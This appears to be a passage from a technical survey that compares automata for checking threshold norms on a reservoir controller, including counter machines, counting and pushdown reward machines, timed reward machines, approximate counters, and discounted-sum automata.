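A machine that can store one number of any size handles N3 with two control states, "live" and "violated". On a good day, the machine adds 1 to the number. On a low day, it subtracts 1 if the number is positive and moves to "violated" if the number is zero. The number has no maximum, unlike the counters in the bounded counting automata described earlier.

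One counter is also enough for the 10% rule, even if the machine can only test whether the counter is zero. The machine divides the balance by nine, stores the whole part in the counter and keeps the remainder, from 0 to 8, in its control state. Nine good days increase the counter by 1. A low day lowers the counter by 1, or breaks the norm if the counter is already zero, because it would make a balance of 8 or less negative. This takes nine live control states and a violated state.

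With two counters and zero tests, a machine can simulate any computer program. The proof, which goes back to Marvin Minsky, starts from a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Two stacks can hold the tape, one for the symbols on each side of the current position.
2. A stack of zeros and ones is a binary number. Putting a symbol on the stack doubles the number and may add 1, and taking one off halves it.
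3. To double a counter, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 2 to a spare counter, until the zero test shows that the first counter is empty. Halving works similarly. The two stacks and the spare make three counters.
4. A single number of the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ can hold three counters *a*, *b* and *c*. A second counter helps to multiply and divide this number.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every two-counter machine whether it reaches its violated state. If norms can be written as two-counter machines, no general method can tell whether two drafts of a norm mean the same thing, or whether a controller can comply with a norm. For finite automata, searching through the states answers these questions. Monitoring a particular trace remains easy as long as the machine makes only one move per event.

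A controller that must obey two norms like N3 also needs two counters, but this case is less serious because N3 uses the zero test only to declare a violation. Simulating a computer also requires zero tests after which the machine carries on. A rule that lets the controller skip a report only when low and other days are exactly equal would require such a test. For any number of norms like N3, an algorithm that Richard Karp and Raymond Miller published in 1969 can decide whether a finite system has a run that reaches a given state and keeps every surplus at zero or above.

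### Subtraction, sums and averages in temporal logic

The counting LTL of Laroussinie and colleagues can express N3 as `not eventually[#low - #other > 0] true` if its constraints may subtract one count from another. But this extension makes satisfiability and model checking undecidable, even if each constraint contains only one comparison. Their proof uses two-counter machines whose instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, or halt.

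They turn the machine's program into a finite system that has states for the instructions but no counters. At each test, the system can take either the branch for "zero" or the branch for "not zero", so most of its runs do not follow the program correctly. Labels record every addition, every subtraction and every "zero" branch. A formula then says that at least one of the following is true of a run:

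- The run reaches the halt instruction.
- At some point, a counter has had more subtractions than additions.
- The run takes a "zero" branch for a counter that has had more additions than subtractions.

A run without these errors follows the program exactly. The program therefore halts if and only if every run of the system satisfies the formula, so a model checker for this logic would solve the halting problem.

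The result concerns the logic as a whole, but N3 alone is easy to check against a finite system. If each low day has weight −1 and every other day +1, a standard shortest-path algorithm determines whether some run reaches a negative total. Laroussinie and colleagues also note that in their counting version of CTL, model checking with a single comparison of this kind takes polynomial time.

Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal specifications with accumulative values*, study the boundary more generally. They add assertions about sums and running averages to temporal logics. An example is Sum(*v*) ≥ *c*, where *v* is a number the system produces at every step and the sum runs from the start. They also include a controlled form of accumulation, which can express a limit on, for example, the average waiting time between a request and a grant.

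Boker and colleagues find a branching-time logic in which model checking with these assertions is decidable, and show that it is in a sense the largest one. Adding the operator "on some run, always" or "on some run, until" makes the problem undecidable, which rules out both CTL and LTL. With "on some run, always", a formula can require a condition on the sums to hold at every step of one run, which is needed to simulate a counter machine. N3 needs neither operator, because it requires only that no run ever reach a negative sum, with *v* = 1 on good days and *v* = −1 on low days.

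Discounting is easier to combine with LTL. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) defines a logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1, and the value of an "eventually" requirement falls the longer it takes to fulfil. Model checking remains decidable for any set of discounting functions, but adding an averaging operator makes some problems undecidable.

Even so, N4, the limit on a discounted sum, may not always have a finite automaton. A machine for N4 can store the remaining budget in today's units. The budget starts at *B*, and a day with shortfall *x* changes it from *r* to (*r* − *x*)/γ. Suppose shortfalls are whole numbers of centimetres, at most *M*, and *B* is a whole number.

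With γ = 1/2, the new budget is 2(*r* − *x*), which is again a whole number. Once it reaches 2*M*, no later shortfalls can exhaust it, so 2*M* + 2 states are enough. With γ = 0.9, the budget can go from 5 to 50/9 to 500/81, and the denominators keep growing. Infinitely many budgets can occur below the level at which the norm is safe, and for any two of them, some sequence of shortfalls exhausts one but not the other, so N4 has no finite automaton for this γ.

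### Counting reward automata

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, give reward machines counters so that a learning agent can follow rules such as N3. A counting reward automaton with *k* counters is a tuple ⟨*U*, *F*, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, *u*₀⟩:

- *U* is a finite set of control states, *F* is a finite set of terminal states, and *u*₀ is the start state.
- Σ contains every set of events that may occur together in one step.
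- δ is the transition function. It takes the control state, the current events and one bit for each counter, and it returns the next control state and a whole number, possibly negative, to add to each counter.
- λ takes the same inputs and returns a reward function from the set Δ.

The bit for a counter is 0 if the counter is zero and 1 otherwise. A counter can affect the next transition or the reward only through this zero test.

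Their running example takes place on a grid where some squares show letters. The agent has to visit A *N* times, then B, then C *N* times, written A^N B C^N. After *N* visits, the A turns into a B, and *N* varies between episodes. The automaton has two control states besides the terminal one. In the first, each A adds 1 to the counter, and B leads to the second state. There, each C subtracts 1. When the counter returns to zero, the automaton gives a reward of 1 and stops.

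For learning, Bester and colleagues combine the environment with the automaton's configurations. Each state of the resulting MDP consists of an environment state, a control state and the values of all counters. They limit episodes to *H* steps, so no counter can exceed Γ = *H* × the largest increment. With *H* = 100 and increments of 1, the example's two control states and one counter give up to 202 configurations. A second counter would raise this to 20,402.

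The bound Γ can be far higher than any value the counter reaches. For example, an automaton for N1 could load the limit *k* into its counter and then subtract 1 on each low day. With *k* = 9 and a season of 90 days, Γ is 810, but the counter never exceeds 9. A high bound adds computation because their learning algorithm makes a counterfactual update for every configuration up to Γ after each step, though they suggest limiting these updates to counter values the agent has already encountered.

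#### What their experiments measured

Bester and colleagues tested the automata in three experiments. The first used the task A^N B C D^N and ran 40 independent trials. With a single counting automaton, the agent learned to solve the task for all values of *N*, and it needed fewer environment steps than with reward machines and counterfactual updates. The comparison disadvantaged the reward machines because each value of *N* had its own machine and its own policy, which the agent had to learn separately. A single reward machine covering all values of *N* up to a limit could have let the agent share experience across those values.

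In the second experiment, with five trials, an agent in an office had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each letter, and deliver everything without breaking a decoration. The automaton used three control states and two counters. A reward machine for the same task needs one state for each combination of stage and counter values, so its size grows with the maximum number of letters. The agent using the counting automaton again learned considerably faster. If the reward machine lists the same configurations, both agents fill in the same table of values, so the difference probably comes from how the algorithms were set up rather than the counters.

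The third experiment supports this interpretation. The agent had to deliver exactly one letter, which requires no counter, and it used a neural network instead of a table. Over ten trials, the two methods performed about equally well, which Bester and colleagues expected because the methods are equivalent on such tasks. ChatGPT produced the automaton from an English description, but because the automaton had no counters, the experiment does not test whether a language model can write a counting automaton correctly.

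#### Whether the extra power is free

Bester and colleagues say that the greater expressive power of counting reward automata "does not come at the cost of increased automaton complexity". They prove that a counting reward automaton can imitate any reward machine using the same number of states and transitions, by leaving its counters at zero. The claim holds for the size of the state diagram. With a small diagram, a designer can check three control states by eye and raise the limit without building a new machine. By contrast, Bester and colleagues needed complicated programs to generate the reward machines for their office task.

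As with the counters for N2, the smaller diagram does not help a planner or a table-based learner, which still needs a value for every configuration that can occur. For N3 over 90 days, the diagram has one live control state, but the counter can have any value from 0 to 90. Five such norms on independent events would have up to 91⁵ combinations of counter values, about 6.2 billion, for each environment state.

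Bester and colleagues also claim that their automata can express any reward function that a Turing machine can compute. This is hard to reconcile with the bound Γ. A machine that makes one move per step has at most |*U*| × (Γ + 1)^*k* live configurations, a number that grows only polynomially with the horizon. Some tasks, such as returning from a place by exactly the same route, need exponentially many. To match a Turing machine, the automata need "silent" moves, which change the counters without reading an event. The definition allows these moves, but a series of them can push a counter past Γ in a single step of the environment.

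They also understate what reward machines can do when they write that any problem that involves counting visits to a state is beyond existing methods. N1 involves counting, and a reward machine handles it with *k* + 2 states. Reward machines fail only when the count has no limit. The horizon limits the count in all of these experiments, so a sufficiently large reward machine could represent each task.

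### Stacks

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses returning by the same route as one of its main examples. A pushdown reward machine has a finite set of control states and a stack, a list from which it can read and remove only the most recent symbol. As the agent travels to a treasure, the machine adds the direction of each step to the stack. On the way back, the top symbol shows which step the agent has to reverse next.

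Pushdown automata can express more than automata with one counter but less than automata with two. To imitate one counter, the stack holds as many copies of a single symbol as the counter's value, above a bottom marker. For N3, each good day adds a symbol and each low day removes one. A low day that comes when only the marker is left breaks the norm.

Learning from the full contents of the stack is no easier than learning from a counter, because a route of *n* steps in four directions can take 4ⁿ forms, or 1,048,576 for ten steps. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top *k* symbols. With four directions and *k* = 1, such a policy distinguishes at most five cases, including an empty stack, however long the episode is. The researchers also prove that any counting reward automaton for a similar task, recognising a string followed by its reversal, needs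 a number of counter combinations that grows exponentially with episode length.

They compared the machines in mazes of three sizes. Each episode had a limit on steps and on computing time, and the counting automaton had to store the route as a number in base 4, which took exponentially many operations as the route grew:

| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol only | learned | learned | learned |
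| Full stack | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters with counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

The agents with counters failed partly because the episodes ran out of computing time, so the table does not show how much experience they would have needed. On a version of A^N B C^N, which needs only one counter, the agent with counterfactual updates did about as well as the one that saw the top of the stack, though its results varied more. That version turned A into B with probability 1/2 after each visit, so the counts were usually small.

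For threshold norms, the top of the stack contains much less information. All the symbols in a stack for N3 are the same, so a policy that sees the top *k* can distinguish surpluses only up to *k*. In another of their experiments with this structure, the stack started with one to five identical paint-stain symbols, and the agent had to choose how much soap to request, with a larger penalty for larger requests. They trained five agents, which saw between one and five symbols. The policies improved with each additional symbol, and only the agent that saw all five always requested the right amount.

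Varricchione and colleagues offer a test for whether the top *k* symbols are enough. It solves the product with the full stack and checks whether states that look the same to the limited policy have equal values and the same best actions. A designer can use the test on a small version of a task, but using it on the full task requires the computation that the limited policy was meant to avoid.

### Stored values

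The Runtime Monitoring Language is for checking the events of a running program against a specification. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses its monitors as reward machines. A monitor's state is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, together with any stored values. A specification can store a number from an event, change it and compare it directly with another number, so it can express both N3 and a limit that the town announces at the start.

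Since stored numbers can grow without limit, a monitor may have infinitely many states, and standard table-based learning is then not guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues restricted their experiments to tasks with finitely many monitor states. They do not establish exactly which rules the language can express.

Their main experiment uses an announced limit. The agent visits A once and receives a number *N* from 1 to 10, and must then visit B, C and finally D *N* times. They ran 20 trials for each *N* and compared their method with counting reward automata. For *N* up to 3, their method learned faster than a counting automaton with plain Q-learning and slower than one with counterfactual updates. Above 3, only their method succeeded, because they had built the counting automata with transitions for the numbers 1 to 3 only. Seven more transitions, each adding the announced number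 to the counter, would have covered the whole range. The experiment shows that a stored variable saves the designer from listing the possible values, but it gives little evidence about how much training an agent needs.

A counting reward automaton can check whether a count has reached a constant *M* by loading *M* into a counter at the start, subtracting 1 for each event, and testing for zero. The number of control states does not depend on *M*. This contradicts another argument by Donnelly and colleagues, that the check needs a number of branches proportional to *M* because the automaton's transitions can test only for zero.

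Another experiment tested whether the agent needs to observe the monitor's state. With *N* = 1 and 1,000 training episodes, agents that observed the state learned the task, with or without extra rewards for intermediate progress. An agent that received only the monitor's rewards did not learn the task reliably.

The extra rewards would be dangerous under a threshold norm. In these experiments, the agent received 10 points whenever the monitor's state changed, on the assumption that a change means progress. Under N1 the state changes only on a low day, so they would reward the controller for using up its allowance.

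### Clocks

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces timed reward machines, which store elapsed time. Each machine has clocks that all advance together, and its transitions can compare a clock with a constant or reset it to zero. The agent can choose to wait before it acts. For example, a machine can reset a clock whenever the water level recovers, and so require that the water never stays low for more than 48 hours. It cannot use a clock to add up separate low periods, because clocks never pause.

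When time is measured in whole units, finite automata can simulate these machines. If the largest constant in any comparison is *M*, all clock values above *M* have the same effect, so a clock needs only the values from 0 to *M* and one for "more than *M*". A clock can therefore make deadlines easier to write, but it cannot express N3.

In continuous time, there may also be no best policy. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent has to wait for some time, but a shorter wait always earns more. The return approaches 11.3 as the wait approaches zero, but never reaches it. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies that come close to the best possible return, using a finite model in which clock values lie very near whole numbers.

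They tested both kinds of time in two standard environments: a taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger, with 500 states, and a slippery frozen lake, with 64. The learning runs had at most 300,000 steps. The number of clock settings below follows from dividing the size of the whole-unit product by the numbers of environment and machine states:

| Environment and machine | Clock settings | Product, whole units | States visited | Product, continuous time | States visited |
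|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 6 machine states | 17 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, 5 machine states | 51 | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen lake, 4 machine states | 51 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen lake, 4 machine states | 3 | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

Training took less than six minutes in every case, and the agents visited only a small part of each product. Roy and colleagues say this is because most of the product is unreachable under any policy. The figures alone are not enough to confirm this, since a learner also misses states that are reachable but rare. The difference is important for a safety norm. A reservoir controller may almost never face a long drought with its allowance nearly used up, but that is the situation in which it most needs to have learned what to do.

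## Approximate automata and the size of their errors

If the exact automaton for a norm is too large, or does not exist, a designer can use a smaller one that gives the wrong verdict on some traces, called its disagreement set. A *strict* automaton errs only by rejecting traces that comply, so the controller can use only part of the slack in the norm. A *lenient* automaton errs only by accepting traces that break the norm.

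The saving depends heavily on the kind of threshold:

| Norm | Exact automaton | Approximate automaton | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 in a season of up to 90 days | none that covers all lengths | 47 states | none within the season |
| At most 1,000,000 low days | 1,000,002 states | about 1,700 states, with random transitions | standard deviation of 5% in the count |
| Total harm of at most 1,000,000 in 100 steps | 1,000,002 states | 2,002 states | rejects some totals above 950,000 |
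| At most 10 low days in any 30 | 30,045,016 states | fewer than 9,300 states | rejects some traces with more than 10 low days in 39 |
| N4 with γ = 0.9 and shortfalls of up to 100 cm | none | 9,002 states | rejects some sums within 1 cm of the limit |

### Exact up to a horizon

Let the horizon *H* be the maximum number of days in a trace. The one-counter machine for N3 becomes a finite automaton if we cap its counter at *c*, so that good days no longer increase the counter once it reaches *c*.

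The shortest trace that this automaton gets wrong has *c* + 1 good days followed by *c* + 1 low days. The counter does not record the last good day, so the automaton rejects the trace although the surplus has only fallen to zero. This trace has 2*c* + 2 days, so a cap of 45, which takes 47 states, is enough for a season of 90 days. No smaller automaton is exact for that season. Histories of 0, 1, …, 45 good days need 46 different states, because for any two of them, some run of low days that fits into the season violates the norm after the shorter history but not after the longer one. The violated state is the 47th.

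Jeffrey Shallit and Yuri Breitbart studied this measure in the 1990s. They called it automaticity, the size of the smallest DFA that agrees with a language on all strings up to a given length. If a norm has a finite automaton, its automaticity eventually stops growing. For N3, automaticity is *H*/2 + 2, rounded down, so doubling the length of the season roughly doubles the size of the automaton.

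The capped counter never exceeds the true surplus, so it is strict on traces longer than *H*. A designer could instead send the automaton to a permanent "safe" state once the surplus reaches 45. By then at least 45 days have passed, so at most 45 remain, which is too few to bring the surplus below zero. This version also has 47 states and is exact for 90 days, but it is lenient on longer traces. The capped counter is the better choice if a season might last longer than 90 days.

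### Why tolerance does not shrink a total

Suppose the limit is *k* = 1,000,000 low days, and the town would tolerate an automaton that also accepts seasons with two million or five million. An automaton that accepts every season within the limit and rejects some larger total still needs *k* + 2 states.

The automaton is in an accepting state after each of 0, 1, …, *k* low days in a row. If two of these states are the same, the low days between them form a loop of accepting states, and the automaton stays in that loop for as long as low days continue. It then accepts any number of low days in a row. To reject at least one such number, it needs *k* + 1 different accepting states and a rejecting one.

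Good days between the low ones do not help. The shortest trace that an automaton rejects never visits a state twice, so if the automaton has at most *k* + 1 states, that trace has at most *k* days and therefore at most *k* low days.

A designer can also put the tolerance below the limit, so that the automaton may reject some totals that comply. By the same argument, an automaton that accepts every total up to 950,000 and rejects every total above 1,000,000 needs at least 950,002 states, so a 5% tolerance reduces the number of states by about 5%.

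Nelson and Yu (2020), in *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting*, use a similar argument for a machine that only has to distinguish counts of at most *T*/2 from counts between 2*T* and 4*T*. If a deterministic machine has at most *T*/4 states, two counts *N*₁ < *N*₂ of at most *T*/2 lead to the same state. Each further *N*₂ − *N*₁ increments return the machine to that state, and one of the resulting counts lies between 2*T* and 4*T*. The machine therefore gives the same answer for *N*₁ and for a count at least four times as large.

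### Counting with coin tosses

Random transitions avoid this problem. Robert Morris described the method in 1978, when he needed to store counts of the 26³ = 17,576 three-letter combinations for a spelling checker. His counter stores a number *X*, which starts at 0. Each event raises *X* by 1 with probability 1/2^X, and the estimate of the true count *N* is 2^X − 1.

The first event always raises *X* to 1. The second raises it to 2 with probability 1/2, so the estimate after two events is either 1 or 3, with an average of 2. The average is correct for every *N* because an event raises *X* with probability 1/2^X, and the estimate then grows by 2^X, so each event adds 1 on average.

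For a million events, *X* is usually around 20, but the standard deviation of the estimate is about 71% of the count. A smaller base reduces the error. With base 1 + *a*, an event raises *X* with probability 1/(1 + *a*)^X, the estimate is ((1 + *a*)^X − 1)/*a*, and its variance after *N* events is *aN*(*N* − 1)/2. With *a* = 0.005, the standard deviation is 5% of the count, and *X* is about 1,700 when the estimate reaches a million. In a product with an MDP, the coin toss becomes part of the transition probabilities, so the planner handles about 1,700 copies of the environment instead of a million.

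This automaton is neither strict nor lenient, and it has no fixed disagreement set. Two identical seasons can receive different verdicts, which may be unacceptable if a verdict has legal consequences. If the alarm goes off at an estimate of a million, the counter will miss many seasons that exceed the limit only slightly. Setting the alarm at 850,000 leaves a margin of three standard deviations but causes more false alarms.

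#### How small a random counter can be

Suppose the estimate must lie within a fraction ε of the true count, except with probability δ. Earlier analyses of Morris's counter gave a memory requirement proportional to log log *N* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) bits. Nelson and Yu replace the last term with log log(1/δ) and prove that the resulting bound is optimal up to a constant factor. The number of states therefore grows with log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. Reducing the risk of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number of states instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

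They first prove the bound for a new algorithm, then show that Morris's counter also achieves it if an extra counter records small counts exactly. Without the extra counter, *X* stays at 1 after the second event with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). The estimate is then half the true count, and for very small δ this happens far more often than the requirement allows.

The proof of the lower bound first makes the random counter deterministic by always taking the most probable transition from each state. With *M* states, that transition has probability at least 1/*M*, so the random counter follows the deterministic machine's path for *N* events with probability at least 1/*M*^(*N*+1). If δ is much smaller than this, the deterministic machine must also give correct answers. A small deterministic machine cannot do so, by the argument about repeated states.

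"Optimal" here refers to the number of bits. A constant factor in bits becomes an exponent on the number of states, so the result is less tight for a planner, who counts states, than for a programmer, who counts bits. For Morris's counter, the number of states grows as 1/ε², while the lower bound grows only as 1/ε.

Several norms need several counters, whose numbers of states multiply in the product automaton. *On the amortized complexity of approximate counting* (2022) studies whether many approximate counters can share memory and so need less in total than they would separately, and works toward a lower bound that would rule this out. The question also matters for in-memory databases such as Redis, which keeps an approximate counter for every stored item to decide which items to discard.

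### Rounding weighted harms

Suppose that each step causes a whole number of units of harm, and that the total over 100 steps must not exceed 1,000,000. An exact automaton needs 1,000,002 states. A strict automaton can round each harm up to the next multiple of 500 before adding it. A harm of 1,201 then counts as 1,500, and the automaton needs only the 2,001 totals 0, 500, 1,000, …, 1,000,000.

The rounded total is never below the true one, so the automaton accepts no trace over budget. Rounding up adds less than 500 per step, or less than 50,000 over 100 steps, so the automaton accepts every trace with a total of at most 950,000. Rounding down instead gives a lenient automaton, which accepts every trace within the budget and may also accept traces with totals of up to almost 1,050,000.

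For a budget *B*, *H* steps and a tolerance ε, the grid spacing is ε*B*/*H*, so there are about *H*/ε grid points up to *B*, whatever the budget. For example, with 100 steps and a 5% tolerance, a budget of a billion takes about 2,000 values.

This is consistent with the result on totals of low days. Under N1 each harm is 1 and the limit is at most the number of days, so the grid would be finer than one unit and rounding would save nothing. The method works when a few steps can use up a large budget. It is least accurate on traces with many tiny harms. For example, 100 harms of 1 unit each count as 50,000 units.

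Random rounding reduces the number of values further. On a grid of 5,000, which needs about 200 values, a harm of 1,200 could count as 5,000 with probability 0.24 and as 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. The error at each step has a standard deviation of at most 2,500. Over 100 steps these errors partly cancel, so the total error has a standard deviation of at most 25,000, or 2.5% of the budget. As with Morris's counter, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

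### Windows

Sliding windows are harder to approximate because the automaton also has to subtract low days when they leave the window. In 2002 Mayur Datar, Aristides Gionis, Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani published a method for this, the exponential histogram. It groups low days into buckets whose sizes are powers of two and stores only the date of the most recent low day in each bucket:

1. Each new low day starts a bucket of size 1.
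2. If there are more than *r* buckets of one size, the two oldest of that size merge into one of double the size. This can cause a further merger.
3. A bucket disappears when its most recent low day leaves the window.

With *r* = 2, seven low days in a row end up in buckets of 4, 2 and 1. Recent low days are in small buckets with precise dates, while older ones are grouped into large buckets that each have a single date.

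Only the oldest bucket can lie partly outside the window. Suppose three of the four low days in the oldest bucket have left the window. The window then contains four low days, but the buckets add up to seven. A larger *r* makes this error smaller, because there are at least *r* − 1 buckets of every smaller size, and all of their low days are inside the window. The sum exceeds the true count by less than 1/(*r* − 1) of the true count. Comparing this sum with the limit gives a strict automaton, and *r* = 11 keeps the error below 10%.

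For a window of *n* days and an error of ε, the method needs memory proportional to (log *n*)²/ε bits. Datar and his co-authors also proved that no deterministic or randomized method can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

For "at most 500,000 low days in any 1,000,000", *r* = 11 gives fewer than 200 buckets, each with a 20-bit date. A monitor can store them in less than a kilobyte. But the number of possible configurations still has about a thousand digits, compared with 300,000 digits for the exact automaton, so the histogram does not help a planner.

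For short windows, a cruder method gives automata that fit into a product. For a limit of 10 low days in any 30, the method divides the season into blocks of 10 days. The automaton stores the position in the current block and the number of low days in that block and in each of the three before it. It rejects as soon as these four counts add up to more than 10. When the current block is complete, that block and the two before it cover 30 days, so the automaton leaves the oldest count out of the sum.

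Four such numbers can add up to at most 10 in 1,001 ways, and three can in 286 ways. The automaton needs four numbers at the nine positions inside a block and three at its end, so it has at most 9,296 states, including the violated one, instead of 30 million. The blocks always cover the last 30 days, so the automaton is strict, but they never cover more than 39 days, so it accepts every trace with at most 10 low days in any 39 consecutive days. De Maeyer and colleagues' automata for missed deadlines are lenient instead, which suits a proof that a control system is stable under every permitted pattern of misses.

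### Discounted sums

The exact machine for N4 stores what remains of the budget *B* in today's units, which can take infinitely many values when γ = 0.9. An automaton can keep the number of values finite by rounding each new value down to a multiple of some grid size *g*.

Rounding takes away a little budget every day, and N4 has no horizon, but the total loss is bounded because the losses are discounted too. A loss of *g* on day *t* is worth γ^t*g* on the first day, so all the losses together are worth less than *g*γ/(1 − γ), or 9*g* for γ = 0.9.

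Suppose γ = 0.9, shortfalls are at most 100 cm and the tolerance is 1 cm. The grid spacing can then be 1/9 cm. A remaining budget of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 cm can never run out, so one "safe" state covers all budgets of 1,000 cm or more. The automaton also needs a state for each of the 9,000 multiples of 1/9 cm from 0 up to but not including 1,000 cm, and one violated state, for a total of 9,002. It is strict, and it accepts every trace whose sum is at most *B* − 1, however long the trace is. For γ = 0.99, the same tolerance requires 990,002 states because the grid has to be finer and the safe budget is higher.

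#### Norms with a choice between sums

Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, study a more general machine, the discounted-sum automaton. Each transition has a weight, and the value of a run is the discounted sum of its weights. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the value of a trace is the lowest value of any run on it. Their discount factor λ is 1/γ, so γ = 1/2 corresponds to λ = 2.

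Suppose the reservoir has two gauges, and the town counts whichever gives the smaller discounted sum of shortfalls over the season. A nondeterministic automaton can choose a gauge on the first day, but a deterministic one has to track the gap between the two sums, because later days may change which is smaller.

Boker and Henzinger define the gap of a state in the original automaton as the extra cost of reaching it compared with the lowest-cost run so far, in today's units. Their construction extends the subset construction by storing a gap with each state. Every day, it adds the difference in the new weights to each gap and multiplies the result by λ.

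If λ is at least 2 and no two weights differ by more than *m*, a gap of 2*m* or more can never close, so the construction discards it. When λ and all the weights are whole numbers, the remaining gaps are whole numbers, so there are finitely many. An automaton with *n* states then has a deterministic equivalent with at most *m*ⁿ states.

When λ is not a whole number, gaps can lie arbitrarily close together. For every such rational λ, Boker and Henzinger construct an automaton that has no deterministic equivalent. A whole-number λ guarantees a deterministic equivalent only if every state has a transition for every input. Otherwise, a run with a very high discounted sum may become the only one that can continue.

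An approximate deterministic automaton always exists, provided that every state has a transition for every input. Here "approximate" means that its value differs from the original by at most ε on every trace, so its verdict on a threshold can be wrong only if the true value is within ε of the limit. One way to build it is to store the whole beginning of the trace up to the point at which later days no longer matter. The other is to round the gaps to a grid, as in the automaton for N4. The following figures come from their formulas for two input letters, an original automaton with two states, a largest weight difference of 16 and an error of at most 1/2:

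| λ | γ | Days to store | States if the automaton stores the beginning | States if it rounds the gaps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 0.889 | 43 | about 9 × 10¹² | 4.2 million |
| 1.0078 | 0.992 | 981 | about 10²⁹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |

Rounding is far better when the future counts for nearly as much as the present, but Boker and Henzinger prove that the number of states still has to grow exponentially in the number of digits of precision, and also in *k* if λ = 1 + 2^−k. With the discount factor and precision fixed, it can also grow exponentially with the size of the original automaton, up to a limit. They note that automata for plain sums and averages have no such approximations in general, because the influence of later days never fades.

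#### Thresholds instead of optima

In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) use discounted thresholds in games between a controller and an adversarial environment. They ask whether the controller can keep the cost within a given limit, rather than looking for the lowest cost it can guarantee. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for accepting a solution that is good enough.

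Their method builds a comparator, an automaton that accepts a sequence of costs if their discounted sum satisfies the limit. The comparator stores the distance between the costs so far and the limit, and it merges all distances from which no future costs can change the verdict. Bansal and colleagues prove that a finite comparator exists for all thresholds of this kind if and only if the discount factor, again 1/γ, is a whole number *d*. The comparator's size is then proportional to μ*n*/(*d* − 1), where μ is the largest cost and *n* is the number of digits needed to write the limit in base *d*, counting a repeating part once.

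The product of the game and the comparator is an ordinary game about avoiding or reaching certain states, which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to the product's size. Value iteration needs more rounds as the number of states grows, and the numbers it handles get longer in every round.

In tests on 291 games derived from LTLf formulas, with random costs of at most 5 and *d* = 2, value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the comparator method solved games with more than 50,000. Value iteration can stop early once the limit is clearly above or below the achievable cost, but with early stopping its running time varied widely and rose sharply for limits close to the optimum.

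A comparator also combines easily with other norms. A planner can add the automaton for an LTL formula to the same product and look for a controller that satisfies the formula and keeps the discounted cost within the limit. Earlier work had shown that optimisation extends in this way only to very simple temporal goals.

Requiring *d* to be a whole number is a severe restriction, however. With *d* = 2, each day counts half as much as the day before, and a shortfall a week from now counts for less than 1% of one today. Every other allowed value discounts even more steeply. A discount factor such as γ = 0.99 is more plausible for a reservoir, but the exact method doesn't cover it.

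*Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022) fills this gap with approximate comparators for discount factors of the form 1 + 2^−k. For a norm that requires a discounted sum of at least *v*, the comparator uses a lower approximation of the sum. Any controller the method finds therefore meets the norm, but the method may miss controllers that meet it only narrowly.

### More good days than low ones

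Suppose the town replaces N3 with a weaker norm that requires good days to outnumber low ones when the season ends. For a known horizon, a capped counter is again exact. For seasons of any length, *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* (Sin'ya, 2020) presents a theorem by Eisman and Ravikumar showing that no lenient finite automaton is useful here. A lenient automaton accepts every trace with more good days than low ones. By the theorem, the share of traces that any such finite automaton rejects tends to zero as traces get longer, although about half of all traces break the norm.

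To see why, suppose a lenient automaton with *m* states rejects a share of traces that does not tend to zero. A long random trace almost certainly contains 2*m* good days in a row, so the automaton must reject some trace with such a block. Removing every loop in the automaton's run before and after the block leaves fewer than *m* days on each side, and the automaton still ends in the same rejecting state. The shortened trace has at least 2*m* good days and at most 2*m* − 2 low ones, so it complies, and a lenient automaton must not reject it.

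The same argument, with low days in place of good ones, shows that a strict automaton accepts almost no traces. A designer therefore cannot bound the norm with a strict and a lenient automaton that agree on most long traces, however many states they have.

Sin'ya extends the theorem to norms that require more than *m* good days for each low one. With *m* = 9, fewer than 10% of the days may be low, and the share of compliant traces tends to zero. A lenient automaton still accepts almost every trace, so nearly all the traces it accepts violate the norm.

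By contrast, a norm that requires *equally many* good and low days has good approximations. An automaton can store the remainder when the difference between the two numbers is divided by *k*, and accept if the remainder is zero. It accepts every balanced trace. For odd *k*, the share of all traces that it accepts tends to 1/*k*, so 101 states bring the errors down to about 1%. A nonzero remainder shows that the two numbers differ, but not which is larger.

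#### What "almost all" means here

These shares count all traces of a given length as equally likely, as if each day were low with probability 0.5, independently of the others, which is not how a real reservoir behaves. If the probability is 0.1 instead, good days almost always outnumber low ones in a long season, so an automaton that accepts everything is nearly always right, whereas at 0.6 the same automaton is nearly always wrong.

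The theorem still holds after this change, because a long random trace contains every fixed block if both kinds of day have positive probability. A lenient automaton accepts almost everything in both cases. Whether that is a large error depends on how often the norm holds.

#### Why N3 is easier to approximate

N3 imposes its condition on every day of the season, not just the last. The trace "low, good, good" ends with more good days than low ones but breaks N3 on the first day. The theorem does not apply to N3 because a breach of N3 is permanent, whereas the majority can switch between low and good days any number of times.

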